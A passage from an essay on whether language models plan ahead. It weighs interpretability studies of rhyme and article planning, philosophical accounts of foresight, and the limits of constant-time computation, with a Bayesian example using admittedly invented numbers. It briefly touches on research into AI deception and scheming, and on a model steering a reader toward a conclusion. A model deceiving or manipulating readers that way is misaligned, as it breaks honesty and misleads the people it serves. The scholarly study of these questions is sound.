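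The order in which abilities appear supports this view, since Qwen3 models mastered "is" at 8 billion parameters and "an" only at 14 billion. The effects of instruction tuning also support it, since the tuned versions were much better than the base versions at "is" but somewhat worse at "an". The base versions could do the subtraction, so a lack of arithmetic doesn't explain why they did worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, because the "an" task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning included a lot of mathematics. If planning were a single skill, we might expect tuning to change both results in the same direction.

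Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why next-token training may not encourage planning very strongly. If a model gives "an" too low a probability, the training text supplies "an" anyway and the model predicts the next word from there, so it never has to finish a sentence it began badly. A model that learned by reinforcement from its own complete answers would have to continue from its mistakes, so it might face more pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this idea, but if it is right, evidence from next-token training may underestimate how much some current models plan.

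The opposing case starts from similarities between the circuits. In the tasks with articles and verbs, features for a planned word activate features that choose the word before it. In the same way, the "rabbit" features in the rabbit couplet activate features for comparisons. The model also seems to use the same features for planned words as it does for those words in other contexts. It might therefore have a general way of planning, with only the last step differing between tasks. Maar and colleagues likewise take similarities between rhyming circuits in different models to suggest a general mechanism.

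But these similarities are less informative than they look. Backward planning by definition requires a representation of a later word to affect the words before it, so circuits that do it will have roughly the same shape even if they developed separately and share no components. We would learn more by finding that several kinds of planning depend on the same component.

Lindsey and colleagues found this kind of sharing in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in simple sums, in a table of astronomical measurements, and in a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature in the citation with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude was therefore using a general method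 of addition even though nobody had asked it to add.

Nobody has shown anything similar for planning in language models, and there is some evidence against it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, changing only those heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. The heads that carried rhymes did little when models answered questions, and a different head seemed to matter most for that task. This favours the piecemeal view, but four couplets are too few to rule out a shared component elsewhere in the network.

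A model could still have foresight over a wide range of tasks if it had enough separate planning circuits. Human abilities may be piecemeal too, since someone can be good at planning journeys but bad at planning for retirement. But if planning is piecemeal, evidence of it in one task tells us less about other tasks. If "rabbit" and "accountant" depend on separate circuits, neither gives us much reason to expect the same model to plan an essay.

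### What would support a general claim?

Researchers could estimate how often a model plans by testing for planning at random points in a random sample of the texts people ask it to write. They would also need to sample many kinds of task in which looking ahead would help, including some that were rare in training, to find out how widely it plans. The existing studies concentrate on rhymes, grammar and short programs, where researchers can identify in advance the later word that the model might plan for.

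To show that a model generally plans ahead, studies would also have to report the cases that their method couldn't classify. In Nainani and colleagues' study, 13 of 60 exercises showed planning, or 22%, and another 36 had no label. If the model had also planned in all 36, the figure would be 82%. Leaving them out gives 13 of 24, or 54%, but this assumes that the unlabeled exercises are like the others.

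Even with a perfect method and a random sample, 24 cases would be too few. For a share p in a sample of n cases, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n].

With p = 0.54 and n = 24, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. To reduce it to 5 points, researchers would need about 380 labelled cases.

A choice between "planned" and "improvised" may also be too crude, because Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated. If a plan and a habit favour the same word, researchers should estimate how much each contributes. They should also test their method on networks known to plan, to estimate how many plans it misses.

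Detailed tracing takes so much effort that a large survey would be difficult, but steering takes much less. Researchers could use steering to screen thousands of cases and then trace a random selection, including some where steering had no effect. They would need to use several model families and compare base and tuned versions. Hanna and Ameisen tested only one family to focus on the effects of size. They add that comparing families is currently hard because similarly capable models lack suitable tools.

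Longer plans are also harder to study because there may be no single word to trace back from. A model might, for example, arrange an argument so that the reader will accept its conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion. They think this is possible but say researchers have rarely tried it. Until researchers do this more often, claims about planning will mostly concern the next few words or, at best, the end of a line.

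The evidence of planned rhymes in newer Claude models, described earlier, comes from one couplet per model, so it doesn't broaden the sample. The trend within Qwen3 is some reason to expect more capable models to plan in more kinds of cases. But size isn't the only factor, since Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B used rhyme information at the line break while a much larger Llama model did not. A developer with full access to its own model could run the survey described here and publish the failures along with the successes.

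## Can a finding about mechanism justify a claim about mind?

Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the line about the starving rabbit. Before starting the line, it represented the last word, and that representation shaped the words leading up to it. Someone could accept this and still deny that the model had foresight, because the finding is about a mechanism and foresight is something that minds do. Morgan's allowance for independent evidence lets researchers bring such findings into the dispute, but it doesn't establish what they are evidence of.

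Heating controllers that learn how long a house takes to warm up raise the same problem, though they are much simpler. If the owner wants 20 degrees at seven in the morning, the controller might start the boiler at six on a mild night and at half past four on a freezing one. It stores a target for a future time and sets the start time to meet it. Few people would say the controller has foresight, but it isn't obvious what it lacks that the rabbit circuit has.

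### Foresight as a role

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other states, not by what it is made of. If foresight is defined by the role of guiding present choices by a represented outcome, then anything that fills that role is foresight, whether it consists of neurons or of activations in a transformer. Findings about mechanism are then the right kind of evidence for foresight.

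Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply this approach to understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how it hangs together, and they look for mechanisms in language models that make such connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding, in which one feature unifies many descriptions of the same thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
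- State-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features into facts and may update them as things change. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, keeps track of every disc on a board it has never seen. When researchers changed the recorded colour of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
- Principled understanding, in which a compact circuit replaces a store of memorised cases. A small transformer learned to add numbers on a loop that returns to 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its examples, then learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation, which also worked for new sums.

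Beckmann and Queloz include the circuit for planning a poem among those that support the third kind, which seems generous. The addition circuit qualifies because one method covers every case, but nobody has shown that Claude has a single method for planning. The Sokoban network is a better example, since the same few kernels build routes through wall layouts it has never encountered.

The functionalist answer depends on what role a state must play to count as foresight. If foresight requires only that a stored outcome guide a present choice, the heating controller has it. If the outcome must also be open to revision and available for many different goals, the rabbit circuit meets only some of these requirements. A functionalist can accept that foresight comes in degrees, with very little in the controller, more in the Sokoban agent and much more in a person saving for retirement. This position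 is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system belongs with minds or with heating controllers, which is often what people want to know when they ask whether it has foresight.

One part of a model can also fill a role while other parts determine what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. They give the example of the argument that all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, and therefore some apples are institutions. The argument is valid, given that there are apples, and researchers have found a circuit that processes its logical form correctly. But models are less likely to accept it than an argument about apples and fruit, because other mechanisms respond to the absurd premises. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann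 and Queloz think we have a distinctive ability to override them. They therefore hesitate to infer understanding in the model from understanding in a circuit, and the same hesitation makes sense for foresight.

### Foresight as a successful prediction

Circuits matter less on Dennett's account of mental states, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts for language models. On this account, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Dennett called treating a system this way the intentional stance. A rival view holds that a system has a belief only if something inside it has a matching structure, such as a sentence in an inner language. If Dennett is right, people who cite the "rabbit" feature as proof of foresight and people who ask for better circuit evidence both give too much weight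 to internal mechanisms.

To apply the stance to couplets, we would treat Claude as a poet who wants the second line to rhyme and chooses words to make that happen. We would expect Claude to rhyme, and rarely to reach the end of a line where no rhyming word makes sense. We would also expect the middle of the line to change if we asked for an ending that didn't rhyme. If these predictions did better than those of any simpler description, the attribution would be justified. It wouldn't be justified in any interesting sense for the heating controller, because we can predict the controller just as well from the temperature and the time the house takes to warm up.

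The obvious objection to the intentional stance is Block's conversation machine, which picks its replies from a stored list. For an hour, we could predict those replies by treating the machine as intelligent. A defender of the stance can answer that any real system we can predict this way across unfamiliar situations must contain something better than a list. This answer is plausible, but it concedes that the internals matter indirectly, because they explain why the predictions succeed.

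Knowing a system's internals can also improve predictions of its behaviour. In many of the forgotten puzzles, Leela represents a winning sacrifice but plays a quiet move. Someone who had only watched its games might correctly predict the quiet move. But they would need to know what its earlier layers represented to predict that Leela would play the sacrifice once researchers weakened its bias toward safe moves. How much the internals matter depends on which behaviour we want to predict. They may add little for ordinary couplets, where planning and improvisation predict the behaviour equally well.

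### Foresight as someone's concern

A deflationist can accept every finding about the rabbit circuit and still object to the word "foresight". When we say that a woman showed foresight by taking her umbrella, we may imply that she can imagine how it would feel to get soaked, that she would mind, and that she thinks of the person who would get wet as herself. The word would then imply experience, concern and a self, and none of the experiments on couplets tested for these. The deflationist doesn't have to show that Claude lacks them, just that the evidence doesn't bear on them. In that case, researchers should report only that an early representation of the last word influences the line.

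*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts to find language in apes, takes a more moderate position. It accepts that researchers can reasonably use words for human mental states when describing a model, but asks them to check what each word implies. To deceive, for example, an agent must mislead another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. If experiments can't establish both, researchers should be cautious about calling the behaviour deception.

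By this standard, whether we may use "foresight" depends on what the word implies, and it doesn't seem to always imply experience or concern. A bored child can see a checkmate coming without caring about it or imagining how it will feel. Words for mental capacities can also take on a thinner sense when we apply them to machines. When we talk about a computer's memory, for example, we don't mean that it recalls past experiences. Deflationists are right that circuits of this kind give us no evidence about whether a model feels anything, and that many readers will take "foresight" to mean more than the experiments support. That is a good reason to specify which sense we mean, but not to stop using the word.

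### Does constant time per token rule out planning?

Sceptics about the architecture dispute what we granted at the start. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is the yes-or-no question of whether a given theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic.

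1. If the theorem follows, a program can prove it, but there is no limit on how long that may take. If it doesn't follow, the program may run for ever.
2. A language model asked for an immediate yes or no takes no longer over a hard case than over an easy one.
3. It therefore can't be working out the answer by a method that is reliable in every case.

Kambhampati and colleagues think that a language model, instead of planning, does something closer to retrieving similar material from its training. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes principled reasoning from reaching correct answers by memory and pattern finding, which it calls faking. To look for the difference, Kambhampati and colleagues tested models on block-stacking puzzles, then gave the actions and objects misleading names, which don't affect ordinary planning programs. Without a worked example,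 Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 puzzles with the usual names and none of the 600 with the misleading ones. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But they aren't needed for Kambhampati's argument that a system that takes constant time to produce each word can't be doing principled reasoning.

The argument shows that a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems of unlimited difficulty in one pass, but this doesn't rule out looking a few steps ahead. If each step of look-ahead took two layers, a network with 15 layers could follow a line of play for seven steps, though not for fifty. A chess player with ten seconds for every move is also limited, but we don't conclude that she never thinks ahead. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming requires very little depth. The Sokoban agent also does a fixed amount of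 computation before each move, but it can abandon a blocked route, helped by what it remembers from earlier moves.

Kambhampati and colleagues could accept all this and still say that it isn't planning in their sense. For them, a planner must know what each action requires and does, and must combine actions into a plan that works when carried out, even if its goals interfere with one another. They complain that people mistake general advice, such as a typical plan for a wedding, for a plan that someone could execute. They also say that many claims that language models plan rest on tasks with a single goal or a forgiving world. Writing a couplet fits this description well, since the main difficulty is the rhyme and many different lines will do, but Sokoban doesn't, because one box can block another. So the rabbit result does little to weaken their position on language models, while the Sokoban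 agent is a counterexample to any general rule that a system can't plan if it spends constant time on each action.

A model that spends constant time on each token can still spend more time on some answers than on others. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but each token of written reasoning extends what they can compute. They also describe an experimental model that repeats some of its computation before it answers, without writing anything. It was given a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars and having to get larger jars because something was too big. Its leading answer for what was too big was at first "jars", but changed to the correct "glow sticks" after more repetitions.

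*LexiCon* (2025) tested five models that reason in writing, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, on planning problems with constraints. The models wrote more reasoning when the best plan was longer, so their total computation did adjust to the problem. But their performance fell sharply as constraints were added. With ten constraints, most of the models failed to find any valid plan, even an inefficient one, for most of the problems. Writing more evidently isn't enough to make planning reliable. Kambhampati and colleagues had already objected that asking for written reasoning changes the original task. That is true, but a model and its text can still be credited with foresight together, as the traveller and her itinerary can.

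### Unfair standards and loaded words

A sceptic who finds that a network plans differently from a person, or less well, may conclude too quickly that it doesn't plan. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this anthropocentric bias. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

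The second form, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't reach the answer the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf think we should ask instead whether the model's method is general and flexible. A model that looked up sums in a giant table wouldn't be competent at addition, but one that used an unfamiliar algorithm would be, if the algorithm worked for new numbers. The Sokoban agent builds routes from both ends at once, which few people would do, but on this approach that doesn't count against it.

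The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for combining a human-centred definition of a mental capacity with an exaggerated idea of how well humans exercise it. Refusing to credit Claude with foresight unless it compared several complete lines of verse would be an example, since people who quickly write a birthday rhyme don't do that either.

Researchers can also credit AI systems with too much. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what a network does, and so project a human way of thinking onto the network. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice on both this bias and the opposite one: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

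Experiments can't settle a question if nobody has said what would count as an answer. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with belief. Two researchers trained a probe to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state that carries information isn't a belief unless the system uses that information, and also found that such probes generalised poorly. This criticism of the word "knows" led later researchers to build better datasets and add interventions to test whether the model used the information.

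The word "planning" also needs care, because representing an outcome is not the same as intending it. Williams and colleagues point out that believing the house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire, although both involve representing a burning house. The "rabbit" representation could be a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit" or something more like an intention to end it that way. The two are unusually close in a language model, because its prediction about the next word becomes what it writes. Still, if the line goes in another direction, we would expect the model to drop a mere prediction but to act on an intention by bringing the line back. When researchers steered lines towards "green", the model wrote about a meadow that made the word fit, which looks more like an intention. But a prediction strong enough to influence every word might have the same effect.

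### From one couplet to a model

How much should one successful experiment change our minds? The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose we begin with even odds, or 1 to 1, that a model planned a particular couplet. Researchers then suppress the feature for the expected last word, and the whole line changes as a plan would lead us to expect. To update the odds, we multiply them by

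P(result if planned) ÷ P(result if improvised).

If the test succeeds on 80% of planned couplets and 2% of improvised ones, a success raises the odds that a couplet was planned from even to 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

The false positive rate may be higher than 2%, because a strong intervention can change a line for other reasons. At 10%, the odds are only 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Researchers can sometimes estimate such a rate. For example, when Maar and colleagues tested whether a line led up to its rhyme, they also counted how often models supplied rhymes from other families by chance.

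Now consider the claim that the model plans most of its couplets. Suppose it is equally likely to be a frequent planner, which plans 70% of them, or an occasional one, which plans 30%. This agrees with the even odds for a single couplet. With false positives at 10%, the chance that the test succeeds on a random couplet is

- frequent planner: (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.59
- occasional planner: (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31

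After one success, the odds that the model is a frequent planner are therefore 0.59 ÷ 0.31, or about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%.

That assumes the researchers tested one couplet chosen at random. Suppose they tested ten and published one success without mentioning the rest. A frequent planner would almost certainly produce at least one success, but an occasional planner would also do so with a probability of 1 − 0.69<sup>10</sup>, or about 98%. The published success would then hardly help us tell them apart.

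| | The model planned this couplet | The model plans most couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 50% | 50% |
| After a success, with 2% false positives | 98% | 69% |
| With 10% false positives | 89% | 66% |
| With 10% false positives and one success published out of ten tests | 86% | 51% |

After both discounts, the probability of the claim about the couplet has risen by 36 percentage points, and the probability of the claim about the model by about one. Publishing all ten results would fix this. If seven had succeeded, the probability that the model was a frequent planner would be about 95%. Lindsey and colleagues did better than the worst case in the table because they also reported how often they found no planned word.

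To get from these percentages to a probability of foresight, we also have to decide how likely it is that planning of this kind is enough. Someone who is 60% confident that it is should put the probability that the couplet involved foresight at 0.86 × 0.6, or about 52%. A functionalist who asks only for the simple role would keep the 86%, while a deflationist who is certain that foresight requires more than planning would say the experiment hasn't shown foresight. More thorough tests of the couplet could raise the 86%, but they wouldn't show whether the 60% was right.
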